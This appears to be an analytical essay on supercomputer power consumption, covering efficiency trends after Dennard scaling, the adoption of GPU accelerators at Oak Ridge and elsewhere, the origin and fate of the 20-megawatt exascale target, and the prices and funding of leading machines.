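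*Power Efficiency and the Top500* (Shalf, Kamil and colleagues, 2007) cites two estimates of the power an exaflop machine would need, both extrapolated from existing designs. A Department of Energy report estimated 130 megawatts for a machine in 2016, and the DARPA study estimated 60, including 20 for memory alone. Both assumed a great deal of progress, since an exaflop would have taken nearly 3,000 megawatts at the efficiency of the best machine on the November 2007 Green500, according to EnterpriseTech.

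The table compares these estimates with the power that later leading supercomputers would have needed for exactly one exaflop, calculated by dividing one exaflop by each machine's measured efficiency.

| Basis | Megawatts per exaflop |
|---|---|
| Best efficiency in November 2007 | Nearly 3,000 |
| Department of Energy projection for 2016 | 130 |
| DARPA study | 60 |
| Sunway TaihuLight, 2016 | 166 |
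| Summit, 2019 | 68 |
| Frontier, 2022 | 19 |

The projections of an exaflop machine's power draw were fairly accurate about the hardware, and even slightly optimistic. With the hardware of the fastest machine in 2016, an exaflop would have taken more than the projected 130 megawatts. *Update on Exascale Systems* (Whitt, 2022) reports that Frontier reached 52.23 gigaflops per watt. That is far more efficient than projected, but Frontier arrived six years after the date in the Department of Energy's projection. Laboratories kept the power down by waiting for better hardware instead of building an exaflop machine as soon as they could.

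### Efficiency kept improving

Supercomputers still became more than 100 times as efficient after Dennard scaling ended. Efficiency growth slowed, but the timing doesn't match what we would expect from the end of Dennard scaling alone.

| Machines compared | Period | Yearly growth factor of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest, Cray-1 to BlueGene/L | 1976–2007 | 1.47 |
| Fastest, BlueGene/L to Frontier | 2007–2023 | 1.41 |
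| Most efficient on the Green500 | 2007–2013 | About 1.5 |
| Most efficient on the Green500 | 2013–2023 | 1.3 |
| Most efficient on the Green500 | 2023–2026 | About 1.04 |

The Cray-1's efficiency is calculated from its theoretical peak speed, which makes the first growth rate slightly too low. A study cited by Subramaniam, Saunders and colleagues (2013) found that computing per kilowatt-hour had historically doubled every 1.57 years for computers in general, a growth factor of 1.56 a year. Figures in Semiconductor Engineering's *Supercomputing Efficiency Lags Performance Gains* imply a factor of about 1.38 a year for the fastest machines from 2008 to 2023.

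If a generation of chips takes two years, Dennard's rule would raise efficiency by a factor of 1.66 a year, and shrinking at a fixed voltage would raise it by 1.18. In 2011 Bill Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, expected only a fourfold gain from better transistors by the time exaflop machines arrived in 2018 to 2020, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. Nvidia sells graphics chips and benefits from the view that ordinary processors can't close the gap, but his estimate agrees with the fixed-voltage rate, which gives about a fourfold gain over eight years.

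The measured rate after 2007 lies between 1.18 and 1.66, so improvements other than smaller transistors made up much of the loss. At 1.18 a year, smaller transistors would have made Frontier about 15 times as efficient as BlueGene/L. It was actually about 250 times as efficient, so better processor design, memory, networks and everything else account for the remaining factor of 17. This split is rough, because voltages fell a little after 2007 and wires don't shrink as neatly as transistors.

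Design improvements are harder to repeat than the power savings that once came with each new generation of smaller transistors. A laboratory can replace general-purpose processors with graphics chips only once, for example. Efficiency on the Green500 has barely improved since 2023, which may be a sign that the easier improvements have run out, although three years is too short a period to be sure.

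### How much of the power record this explains

Frontier was about 1,160 times as fast as Roadrunner. If efficiency had followed Dennard's rule for the fifteen years between their listed results, a machine as fast as Frontier would have drawn about 1.4 megawatts, less than Roadrunner did. If transistors had shrunk at a fixed voltage with no other improvement, it would have drawn more than 200 megawatts. Frontier actually drew 22.7 megawatts. The end of Dennard scaling can therefore account for the whole increase in power, if the laboratory would have wanted the same speed in every case.

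That condition is doubtful, because when efficiency grew quickly in the past, buyers used most of the gain for speed. If Dennard scaling had continued, they might have bought a much faster machine that still drew 20 megawatts.

The growth in power draw also fits poorly with when Dennard scaling ended. The power draw of the fastest machine grew at least as quickly between the Cray-2 and the Earth Simulator, before voltage stopped falling, as it has since 2008. It barely grew between 2013 and 2023, long after Dennard scaling ended. Buyers in that decade accepted slower growth in speed rather than use much more electricity.

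## Graphics chips and other accelerators after 2008

Once smaller transistors stopped saving much power, designers had to save it by changing how chips work. Most of the energy in a general-purpose processor, or CPU, goes to things other than arithmetic. An accelerator is a chip that reduces this overhead by doing many simple calculations in parallel, while a CPU runs the rest of the program. Most accelerators in supercomputers are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which chipmakers first developed for video games.

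### Where a processor's energy goes

Keckler (2011), a researcher at Nvidia, reproduced an energy breakdown of the Alpha 21264, a fast CPU of the late 1990s. Its arithmetic unit used 4 percent of the energy. Clock signals and pins used 45 percent, and fetching instructions and deciding their order used 32 percent. A CPU needs this machinery because it is designed to finish a single sequence of instructions as soon as possible. It predicts which way a program will branch, starts later steps early and discards the work if the prediction was wrong.

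For simple operations, the overhead can use far more energy than the arithmetic itself. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) puts the energy needed to add two 32-bit whole numbers at 0.063 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). On a common mobile CPU, the complete add instruction takes more than 250 picojoules, about 4,000 times as much.

A GPU spreads the energy needed to control each instruction over many operations, as vector processors did. Nvidia's designs apply one instruction to 32 sets of numbers at once. If controlling an instruction takes 20 times the energy of the arithmetic, one operation uses 21 units of energy on its own but only 1 + 20/32, or about 1.6, when 32 operations share the control. The real saving is smaller because each operation must still move its own data. Much of the saving is also lost when the 32 calculations follow different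 branches of the program.

GPU designers also use many small cores instead of a few large ones. *Many Core Hardware Architectures* describes Pollack's rule, which says that a core's speed on a single task grows with the square root of its number of transistors. Quadrupling a core's transistors therefore doubles its speed, while four cores of the original size can do four times the work if the task divides neatly. In a lecture example from Black-Schaffer, four large cores together complete 8 instructions per tick at 3 GHz, and 64 small ones complete 64 per tick at 1.5 GHz. The small cores do four times as much in total, although each is only a quarter as fast as a large one. Their lower clock speed also permits a lower voltage, which reduces the energy used per operation.

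Memory access is the other large use of energy. By Keckler's figures for chips of about 2010, multiplying two 64-bit numbers and adding a third took 50 picojoules, while fetching one 64-bit number from a separate memory chip took 1,800 to 2,900 picojoules. GPU designers therefore put small memories next to the arithmetic units, and programmers try to reuse each number many times before fetching another. A GPU also has its own main memory with a wide, fast connection. Transfers over it still take energy, but it keeps thousands of arithmetic units from sitting idle. While some calculations wait about 400 clock ticks for data, the chip works on others.

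Keckler estimated that an Intel CPU used 1,700 picojoules per floating-point operation and an Nvidia GPU used 225, about one-eighth as much. Nvidia stood to benefit from a large gap, but Intel's chip had the advantage of smaller transistors.

### Roadrunner and Tianhe-1A

In 2008, Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, became the first machine to exceed a petaflop on Linpack, reaching 1.026 petaflops. It combined ordinary AMD Opteron CPUs with Cell chips, a version of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. Each Cell had one conventional core and eight simple ones. The simple cores could work only on data in their own small memories, and programmers had to write instructions to move the data in and out. A program that used the whole machine needed separate code for the Opterons, the Cell's conventional core and its simple cores.

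GPUs had a larger market and were easier to program. By 2010 Nvidia had shipped almost 220 million GPUs that could run general-purpose programs. A programmer wrote the steps for one calculation, and the chip ran thousands of copies, each on different data. The programmer still had to find the parts of a program that could run this way and copy data between the CPU's memory and the GPU's.

China's Tianhe-1A, with about 7,000 Nvidia GPUs, became the top-ranked supercomputer in 2010. It was about two and a half times as energy-efficient as the machine it overtook, Oak Ridge's Jaguar, which had only CPUs. Jaguar ran Linpack at 1.76 petaflops on 7.0 megawatts.

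### From Jaguar to Titan

Oak Ridge upgraded Jaguar in place to create Titan in 2012. Both machines had 18,688 nodes (The Register, 2012) and occupied the same space, which makes this the best case for measuring what a laboratory did with accelerators.

The upgrade had two stages, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Moving to Titan*. By February 2012, each node had one new 16-core Opteron in place of two six-core ones, twice the memory and a faster network connection. The laboratory also put GPUs into 960 nodes so that staff and selected researchers could test their programs. Theoretical peak speed rose from 2.3 to 3.3 petaflops. The Register's figures imply that the CPUs supplied about 2.6 petaflops of the new total, which means that adding GPUs to 5 percent of the nodes increased speed more than replacing the CPUs in all of them.

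In the second stage, every node received a newer GPU. Dally reports in *Throughput Computing* that the finished machine had a peak of 27 petaflops, 90 percent of it from GPUs, and a Linpack speed of 17.59 petaflops. Before Titan was finished, Oak Ridge promised on its web page *Titan Cray XK7* that the machine would use "essentially the same level of power" as Jaguar. The TOP500 list gives Titan's power draw as 8.2 megawatts, 17 percent more than Jaguar's.

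Titan was ten times as fast as Jaguar on 1.17 times the power, so it was about 8.5 times as efficient. With Titan's type of hardware, Oak Ridge could have matched Jaguar's speed on about 0.8 megawatts, or kept power at 7.0 megawatts and reached 15 petaflops. Instead, it used the whole efficiency gain for more computing and also increased power use by 17 percent.

Accelerators accounted for only part of that 8.5-fold gain, because other technology also improved in the three years between the two machines. A CPU-only machine would have needed five times the space and electricity to match Titan, according to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2014). Its power draw would have been about 41 megawatts. Keckler had projected a smaller advantage, with Titan reaching 20 petaflops with GPUs and 6 petaflops with only CPUs on the same power. By these estimates, GPUs made Titan 3 to 5 times as efficient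 as a CPU-only machine, and better CPUs, memory and networking supplied the rest of the gain.

The gain also depended on adapting software to the GPUs. Unadapted programs could use only the CPUs, whose combined peak was barely higher than Jaguar's. The work of adapting a program varied greatly. Dally and colleagues moved a gene-comparison program to a GPU in one day and made it 25 times as efficient, but other scientific programs can be far longer, and their calculations can be harder to separate.

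### Summit and Frontier

Titan's successor, Summit, arrived in 2018 with Nvidia GPUs that contained tensor cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in a single instruction. Multiplying two 4-by-4 tables and adding a third takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, so the overhead of controlling the instruction is spread over 128 operations. Summit's tensor cores work at low precision and mainly help with AI. Al Geist, Oak Ridge's chief technology officer for the project, told the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility that Nvidia revealed them only when Summit was announced. The laboratory had ordered Summit for simulation and found that it was also very good at AI.

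Frontier uses AMD's GPUs instead of Nvidia's, so programmers had to convert code written in Nvidia's own language. The wider effort to prepare software for exaflop machines began in 2016 and involved more than 1,000 researchers from 15 laboratories, 70 universities and 32 companies. Its director, Doug Kothe, said that with such a machine on the way, "you can't afford to let it sit". The work included new applications and software libraries, so only some of it was due to accelerators.

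The table compares successive Oak Ridge machines by Linpack speed and listed power. The last column gives the power the new hardware would need to match the old machine's speed.

| Change | Speed | Efficiency | Power | Megawatts for the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar (2009) to Titan (2012) | × 10 | × 8.5 | × 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Titan (2012) to Summit (2019) | × 8.5 | × 6.9 | × 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Summit (2019) to Frontier (2023) | × 8.0 | × 3.6 | × 2.2 | 2.8 |

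Each of Oak Ridge's three purchases was 8 to 10 times as fast as the machine before it. Power draw barely grew when efficiency rose almost as much as speed, but more than doubled when efficiency rose less. Three purchases are a small sample, but they are consistent with a laboratory that aims for a certain increase in speed and accepts the resulting electricity bill, up to some limit.

Accelerators gain the most speed in low-precision arithmetic. HPL-MxP, a benchmark related to Linpack, does most of its arithmetic at lower precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. Frontier runs it at 11.4 exaflops, 8.4 times its Linpack speed, according to TOP500. For CHIE-4, which SoftBank built from Nvidia's newer B200 chips, the ratio is 24.4. Private AI clusters use the same kinds of chips, so Linpack understates how much their efficiency at AI work has improved.

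### Leaders without accelerators

Accelerators are now common in leading supercomputers but not universal. They were in 291 of the 500 machines (58.2 percent) on the November 2026 list, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). TOP500 had counted 277 in June and 255 six months before that. Only 27 machines were new in November, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). Unless owners added accelerators to older machines, at least 14 of those 27 must have had them to account for the increase since June.

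Seven of the thirteen machines that have led the list since Roadrunner's debut had accelerators. The table pairs four of the other six with an accelerated leader of about the same date and compares their Linpack speeds and listed power.

| Processors only | Gigaflops per watt | With accelerators | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2011 | 0.83 | Tianhe-1A, 2010 | 0.64 |
| Sequoia, 2012 | 2.1 | Titan, 2012 | 2.1 |
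| Fugaku, 2020 | 14.8 | Summit, 2019 | 14.7 |
| LineShine, 2026 | 52 | El Capitan, 2025 | 61 |

The processor-only machines compare well on efficiency, although three of them had the advantage of being newer. Sequoia is the best comparison because it led the list just before Titan and was almost exactly as efficient. So Oak Ridge's claim that a CPU-only Titan would have needed five times the electricity was true only of CPUs like the Opteron. Sequoia's chips had simple, fairly slow cores, which gave Livermore much of the same saving without a separate accelerator.

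Fugaku and LineShine go further in that direction. Dividing TOP500's figures for theoretical peak speed by the number of cores and the clock speed gives 32 operations per core per clock tick for Fugaku and 128 for LineShine, compared with 4 for the older Intel processor in TOP500's worked example. Each LineShine chip has 304 cores running at only 1.55 GHz. Both machines' chips are CPUs because they can run an operating system and a whole program by themselves, but most of their arithmetic comes from wide parallel circuits like those in a GPU. According to Ma (2026), in *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, an article in the state-run Global Times, LineShine's all-CPU design includes "Online Acceleration technology", which further blurs the distinction between CPUs and GPUs.

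LineShine's builders may not have chosen this design freely, since American export controls limit China's access to the best accelerators. Tom's Hardware noted that the machine contains no Western ones. LineShine runs only 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP, which allows lower-precision arithmetic, as on Linpack. TOP500 attributed this small gain to the machine's lack of dedicated low-precision hardware. Machines with accelerators hold the top ten places in the June 2026 efficiency ranking. KAIROS, in first place, is 41 percent more efficient than LineShine, though its small size gives it a slight advantage.

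The choice of chip seems to matter much less for programs whose speed depends mainly on memory. El Capitan is about four times as efficient as Fugaku on Linpack. On HPCG, the benchmark that stresses memory, El Capitan reaches 17.4 petaflops and Fugaku 16.0 at almost identical listed power. El Capitan's advantage per watt is therefore only about 10 percent, even though its hardware is several years newer. That figure is approximate because the power was measured during Linpack, and HPCG may draw less. The comparison still suggests that the large efficiency gains of the accelerator era apply mainly to arithmetic.

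### Was this a change of substrate?

CPUs and GPUs are both CMOS microchips, often made in the same factories, so adding GPUs did not change the substrate. But a change in a chip's design can improve efficiency more than a change in the switching device. Dally and colleagues built a chip called Darwin that only compares genetic sequences. It used 3.1 picojoules for a step that took 81,000 picojoules on an Intel CPU with much smaller transistors, making it about 26,000 times as efficient. Replacing tubes with transistors made IBM's 709 only 13 to 30 times as efficient, although that gain applied to every program the computer ran.

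Geist thought that nothing fundamental had changed. He told the Oak Ridge facility that reaching an exaflop took "very incremental steps" and none of the exotic technology that experts had expected in 2008. That is a fair description of the hardware, but the efficiency gain from Jaguar to Titan was not far below the lower estimate of the gain from replacing the 709. A laboratory deciding how large a machine to buy has much the same choice between more speed and less power whether the gain comes from a new kind of switch or a new arrangement of old ones. Titan is therefore good evidence about how buyers respond to efficiency, even though its underlying technology was old.

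The shift to GPUs is weaker evidence about how a new substrate would develop. The transistorized 7090 could run the 709's programs, whereas Titan's users had to adapt theirs. The rapid gain in efficiency was also brief. Efficiency at Oak Ridge doubled every year between Jaguar and Titan, as GPUs took over most of the arithmetic, but then grew only about 1.3-fold a year from Titan to Summit and 1.4-fold from Summit to Frontier. Transistors, by contrast, kept getting smaller and more efficient for decades after they replaced tubes.

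## The 20-megawatt target for exascale machines

For more than a decade, American planners wanted the first exaflop supercomputer to draw no more than 20 megawatts. A watt is one joule per second, so a machine doing 10^18 operations a second on 20 megawatts can use 20 picojoules per operation. Each extra picojoule per operation would add a megawatt. The 20 picojoules have to cover fetching the numbers and storing the result as well as the arithmetic.

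### Where the figure came from

The earliest known document to set the 20-megawatt limit is the 2008 DARPA study. Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, led the group of 22 experts that produced it. In his slides *Exascale Computing*, Kogge (2009) listed among the group's questions whether an exaflop machine could fit within 20 megawatts and 500 racks. The target date was 2015. In his article *The Tops in Flops*, Kogge (2011) attributed both limits to DARPA.

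According to the full study, reprinted in *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010), the new machine was to fit in roughly the same kind of room as a petaflop machine of 2010, with several thousand square feet of space and several megawatts of power. A thousandfold gain in speed within those limits looked very hard, so the group could assume about twice the space and power. The 20-megawatt target therefore implies about 10 megawatts for the petaflop machine, which is what Oak Ridge had expected such a machine to need. The target covered only the computing equipment, and the group mostly ignored cost.

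Cost probably helps explain why the 20-megawatt figure lasted. A common rule of thumb is that a megawatt costs about $1 million a year. A megawatt used continuously is 8.76 million kilowatt-hours a year, so the rule implies a price of about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 20-megawatt machine would cost about $20 million a year to power, or $100 million over five years.

The Energy Department, which would own the machines, soon had the same limit. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, from 2010, lists three constraints on an exaflop machine: a purchase price below $200 million, a power draw below 20 megawatts, and delivery in 2018. At those figures, five years of electricity would cost half as much as the computer, compared with two and a half times the computer's price at 100 megawatts.

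JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, gave a different justification. Its 2013 report, *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing*, described 20 megawatts as the typical load of a large modern data center. A machine within the limit would therefore need a large building, but not an unprecedented one.

In 2015, the Energy Department's outside advisers on the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC) reviewed its exascale plan. Their *Exascale Computing Initiative Review* called 20 megawatts a "suggested" limit and advised the department to separate essential requirements, such as speed on real programs, from aspirations, such as energy targets. The reviewers worried that if officials publicized the number too early, people would call the project a failure for missing an aspirational goal.

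### What Kogge's group forecast

Kogge's group concluded that engineers could not build an exaflop machine within 20 megawatts by 2015. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Kogge estimated that each operation used about 70 picojoules at the time of the study and expected this to fall to 5 to 10 within a decade. At that level, the arithmetic in an exaflop machine would draw only 5 to 10 megawatts.

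Moving data was much harder. A typical operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so almost 200 bits have to travel to or from some kind of memory, often more than once. Including this traffic, Kogge expected a conventional design of 2015 to use 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation. An exascale machine would then draw 1 to 10 gigawatts, the output of one or several large power stations.

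JASON considered a simpler case, in which a program fetches one 64-bit number from main memory for every operation. At an exaflop, those fetches alone would have drawn 1,300 megawatts with 2013 hardware and an expected 320 megawatts with 2020 hardware. If half of the 20 megawatts went to memory, a program running at that speed on 2020 hardware could make only one fetch for every 32 operations. Programs that reuse each number many times could run at full speed within the limit, but many of the Energy Department's programs do not reuse numbers that often.

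The group therefore started again with a new design, mostly by Bill Dally, then at Stanford University. Each processor chip had 742 simple cores running at 1.5 GHz and a low voltage, with 16 memory chips attached directly to it. A full machine needed 583 racks and 67 megawatts, more than three times the power limit.

Even the 67-megawatt estimate depended on favorable assumptions. The design had 3.6 petabytes of memory, or 0.0036 bytes for each operation per second, whereas supercomputer designers traditionally wanted one byte. It also assumed that programs would rarely need data from distant parts of the machine. According to Kogge, a later study put the power at about 500 megawatts.

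The group recommended research into technologies that no large computer used at the time. One was superconducting logic, which is very fast and uses little power but must be kept extremely cold and had never been combined with a large memory. Others were dense grids of new two-state devices, connections that carry data as light, and chips stacked to shorten the wires between them. The group also wanted manufacturers to redesign ordinary memory chips, which read far more data internally than they send to the processor.

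Scientific Computing reported that the study "sent shock waves" through the field. Later panels mostly agreed with the study. ASCAC's *Top Ten Exascale Research Challenges* (2014) warned that an exaflop machine would draw hundreds of megawatts unless engineers dramatically redesigned hardware and software. JASON was more optimistic about power, judging in 2013 that a machine with a theoretical peak of one exaflop could probably meet the 20-megawatt limit in six to ten years, but with too little memory for many of the department's programs.

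### What the exaflop machines drew

Frontier reached an exaflop in 2022, nine years after JASON's forecast. The table gives Linpack speeds and the TOP500 lists' power figures, which exclude cooling.

| Machine | Exaflops | Megawatts | Megawatts per exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 2022 | 1.10 | 21.1 | 19.1 |
| Frontier, 2026 | 1.35 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| Aurora | 1.01 | 38.7 | 38.2 |
| El Capitan | 1.81 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
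| JUPITER Booster | 1.00 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

Frontier met the target for efficiency, using 19 megawatts per exaflop, but its total power draw was slightly over 20 megawatts in the 2022 run and can reach 29 megawatts. With about a tenth fewer nodes, it could probably have stayed under 20 megawatts in that run and still reached almost exactly one exaflop.

Frontier did better than the planners asked in some respects. Its 74 water-cooled cabinets are far fewer than the 500 racks allowed, and cooling adds only about 3 percent to its electricity use. The 2008 rule of thumb implied that a 20-megawatt computer would need another 14 megawatts for cooling.

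But Frontier arrived seven years after DARPA's date and four years after the date in the 2010 constraints. It has about 9 petabytes of memory, while the Energy Department's 2015 plan called for 128. ASCAC's reviewers had warned that it might be impossible to meet the power and memory targets together, and the department came much closer to meeting the power target. The $200 million price limit did not hold either, since the department announced up to $1.8 billion for exascale hardware in 2018.

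Aurora missed the target by either measure, drawing almost twice the permitted power to deliver barely an exaflop, partly because it reaches only 51 percent of its theoretical peak on Linpack. Dividing its power by that peak instead gives just under 20 megawatts per exaflop, so the result depends heavily on which speed one uses. El Capitan is more efficient than Frontier, but Livermore used the improvement to get a faster machine, which draws well over 20 megawatts.

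In November 2025, Germany's JUPITER Booster became the first machine to deliver a full exaflop of Linpack on less than 20 megawatts, ten years after DARPA's target date.

### Did incremental steps prove Kogge wrong?

Al Geist of Oak Ridge saw the path to an exaflop as a series of incremental steps. He told the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility that "we didn't need special architectures, we didn't need new programming paradigms". His view had changed since 2014, when he and Kogge both sat on the ASCAC panel that found an evolutionary approach "will not be adequate".

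Geist is right about the most exotic proposals. Frontier uses conventional silicon processors and contains no superconducting logic. The commercial market also helped more than the panel had expected, because sales for video games and then AI paid for much of the development of graphics chips.

But Frontier also resembles the design that Kogge's group called aggressive in 2008. That design used large numbers of simple arithmetic units at modest clock speeds, with memory close to the processor. Frontier's graphics chips, which were ordinary products by 2022, follow the same principles and use stacked memory, one of the technologies the group had recommended.

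The Energy Department funded some of the work toward the target. In 2012 it started FastForward, a program in which AMD, Intel and other companies worked on power consumption and reliability. A companion program, DesignForward, covered the assembly of whole machines. Jack Dongarra, who devised Linpack, said the necessary technology had taken about ten years of research. It is hard to know how much of this work the companies would have done without government money, since their other customers also wanted efficient chips.

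Kogge's forecast also concerned 2015, and for that date he was right. Even in 2016, an exaflop would have taken 166 megawatts with the fastest machine's hardware. Roadrunner, the fastest machine in 2008, managed about 0.44 gigaflops per watt, and an exaflop on 20 megawatts requires 50, more than 110 times as many. Engineers would have had to almost double efficiency every year to reach that by 2015. The efficiency of the fastest machines had grown by a factor of 1.47 a year between the Cray-1 and BlueGene/L, and at that rate the improvement would take about twelve years. In 2009 Kogge expected evolutionary progress to produce an exaflop machine "at best 2020ish", with limited memory, which is close to what happened.

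He was too pessimistic two years later, when he wrote that a practical exaflop machine might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future". But he thought a coordinated effort over a decade or more could succeed, and Frontier arrived eleven years after his article. His worry about idle processors was partly justified. He noted that real programs typically used only 5 to 10 percent of a supercomputer's peak speed, and he expected that share to fall as the number of cores grew. Linpack uses a much larger share on the exaflop machines, but El Capitan's poor HPCG result supports his worry for programs limited by memory.

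### A ceiling that people chose

Physics determines how much power a given kind of hardware needs to reach an exaflop, but not how much power a laboratory will supply. An exaflop machine built with Summit's hardware would have drawn 68 megawatts. At about $1 million per megawatt per year, running it would have cost about $49 million a year more than running Frontier's hardware at the same speed. That would have been expensive for a laboratory, but the US government could have afforded it. The government waited for better chips instead, which also made the computer itself cheaper, so the power limit was probably only one of the reasons for waiting.

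Other planners chose different power limits at about the same time. JASON advised the Energy Department not to aim for an exaflop by 2020, because it saw no significant harm to national security from missing that date. It proposed a series of intermediate machines that would sustain 1, 10 and eventually 100 petaflops on real programs, each on 5 megawatts or less. ASCAC reported in 2015 that Japan had set a target of 30 megawatts for the successor to its K computer. That machine, Fugaku, draws 29.9 megawatts and reached less than half an exaflop on Linpack, so it uses more power than the Americans were planning for and is slower.

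The United States has since raised the limit for some machines but not others. In a 2022 request for information about its next supercomputers, the Energy Department asked manufacturers to consider systems of 20 to 60 megawatts. For the next machine at NERSC, its computing center at Berkeley Lab, the department kept the limit at 20 megawatts. Japan's plans for Fugaku's successor, announced in 2025, allow about 40 megawatts. China's LineShine already draws 42.2 megawatts.

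Hardware alone cannot explain these differences, since manufacturers offer much the same chips to most of these buyers. A machine's power limit depends on how much electricity its building can receive and how much its owner will pay each year. Owners can change both, as Oak Ridge did when it brought in new power lines for Frontier. The power draw of the leading machines in the early 2020s therefore partly reflects targets that officials set years earlier, and 20 or 30 megawatts is not a natural size for the largest computer.

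## What governments paid, and why power grew anyway

A laboratory's next computer has a price limit as well as a power limit. According to The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*, governments and universities tend to buy as much computing as a set budget allows. If that budget stayed the same, a machine's power draw would depend only on how many watts of hardware the money could buy.

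### Prices from the Cray-1 to El Capitan

The National Center for Atmospheric Research paid $8.86 million for its Cray-1A in 1977, including nearly $1 million for disks, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*. Frontier cost almost 70 times as many dollars, but a dollar in 1977 bought about as much as five dollars in 2023. The table adjusts for this with the U.S. consumer price index. The last column divides each computer's power draw, excluding cooling, by its price in 2023 dollars.

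| Machine | Year | Price at the time, $ millions | Price in 2023 dollars, millions | Kilowatts per million 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1A | 1977 | 8.9 | 45 | 2.6 |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 55 | 104 | 8 |
| ASCI White | 2000 | 85 | 150 | 13–20 |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 100–120 | 140–170 | 14–16 |
| Jaguar | 2008 | 150–185 | 215–260 | 27–33 |
| Summit | 2018 | About 210 | 250 | 40 |
| Frontier | 2022 | About 600 | 625 | 36 |
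| El Capitan | 2024 | About 600 | 580 | 51 |

Titan is missing because Oak Ridge built it inside Jaguar's cabinets, so its contract price would not cover a whole machine.

Published prices for ASCI Red differ. Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) reported a $46 million agreement. Sandia National Laboratories, the buyer, put the contract at $55 million in *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*, and Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) used the same figure. The price of ASCI White was still an estimate when GAO published it in *Department of Energy Does Not Effectively Manage Its Supercomputers* (1998).

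The prices of Roadrunner and Jaguar are given as ranges because the source probably mislabeled the year of its inflation adjustment. The Next Platform lists the Cray-1A at $36.8 million, ASCI Red at $72 million, Roadrunner at $140 million and Jaguar at $215 million, and labels all four figures as 2023 dollars. But the Cray-1A's 1977 price of $8.86 million was worth about $37 million in 2018 and $45 million in 2023, and ASCI Red's lower price of $46 million comes to $72 million in 2018 dollars. The publication therefore seems to have reused figures from an older article without updating them. The lower end of each range assumes the listed price is in 2023 dollars, and the upper end assumes it is in 2018 dollars.

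That older article, The Next Platform's *HPC Provides Big Bang, But Needs Big Bucks, Too*, put Summit at about $1,000 per teraflop of peak speed, or $207 million for 207 petaflops. The $600 million figure for Frontier and El Capitan is an inference. The Energy Department expected to pay $400 million to $600 million for each machine. The Next Platform had assumed a first budget of $500 million for each, and the department spent 20 percent more than it first budgeted.

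Prices rose about 4 percent a year above inflation from the Cray-1A to Summit. Frontier, four years later, cost two and a half times as much as Summit. From the Cray-1A to Frontier, the real price rose 14-fold, or 6 percent a year. Budgets therefore grew over the long run, but far less than theoretical peak speed, which rose more than ten-billion-fold.

Some individual replacements came much closer to a fixed budget. In 1998 Berkeley Lab planned to replace a $26 million machine with a $27 million one that was about twice as fast. Oak Ridge paid roughly the same for Summit as for Jaguar, after inflation. But Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm to be assembled in New Mexico* gives the price of ASCI Red's successor as $90 million, about 40 percent more than ASCI Red in real terms, for 23 times the peak speed.

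### What a contract price includes

GAO found that contracts could include maintenance, software or money to help the manufacturer develop the machine, as well as the hardware. ASCI Blue Pacific, at Livermore, cost about $95 million, including development and some support. Later programs such as FastForward paid companies for development separately, so Frontier's price leaves out some of the public money spent developing its technology.

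A buyer can also pay less than a machine costs to make. According to The Next Platform, Intel took a $300 million loss on its $500 million contract for Aurora after long delays, which left a net price of about $200 million.

Running the machines costs at least as much as buying them. From 1994 to 1997, seven Energy Department laboratories spent about $300 million on 35 supercomputers and $526 million on operations, including staff and overhead. Electricity was a small part of that. Livermore's computing center paid almost $1 million a year for it, out of total supercomputing costs of $35.2 million in 1997. But Livermore was also spending $12 million to renovate a building for its next machines, mostly to bring in more power.

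Software can also cost more than the computers. The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) was the Energy Department's program to simulate nuclear weapons after the United States stopped testing them. Its 1999 budget request of $516 million included $70 million for computers and $152 million for application software, according to GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999).

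### How a laboratory gets the money

Congress appropriates money a year at a time, so laboratories pay for large machines in installments. The Energy Department planned to pay $21.3 million for ASCI White in 1998, $28.3 million in 1999 and $35.5 million in 2000.

Officials began funding ASCI Red before its program had a budget, taking the first $15 million from a fund for sharing technology with industry, according to *Delivering Insight*, a history of ASCI. They asked for bids in April 1995, gave companies 30 days to reply, and chose Intel in June. The contract required Intel to keep delivering hardware until the machine met its specifications, so Intel bore the risk that the machine would need more processors than planned.

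For the next ASCI purchase, the budget grew to meet the goal. Specialists from Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about which of two designs would work, and the program had money for only one. Gil Weigand, one of its leaders, said he would find the money for both. ASCI wanted a 100-teraflop computer by 2004, before the last scientists with experience of nuclear tests began to retire. In 1995, the program was estimated to cost $1.7 billion from 1996 to 2001. By 1999, the estimate for those years had risen to $2.9 billion. GAO blamed part of the increase on poor estimates.

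The department's laboratories bought these machines mainly to run a small number of very large simulations that smaller machines could not have finished in a reasonable time, rather than to relieve a shortage of computer time. GAO found that the laboratories used only 59 percent of their supercomputing capacity in 1997, and that fewer than 5 percent of the jobs on the largest machines needed more than half of the processors. The department replied that such jobs accounted for more than 80 percent of the work done on ASCI Red. GAO accepted that figure but noted that ASCI Red was busy only 43 percent of the time.

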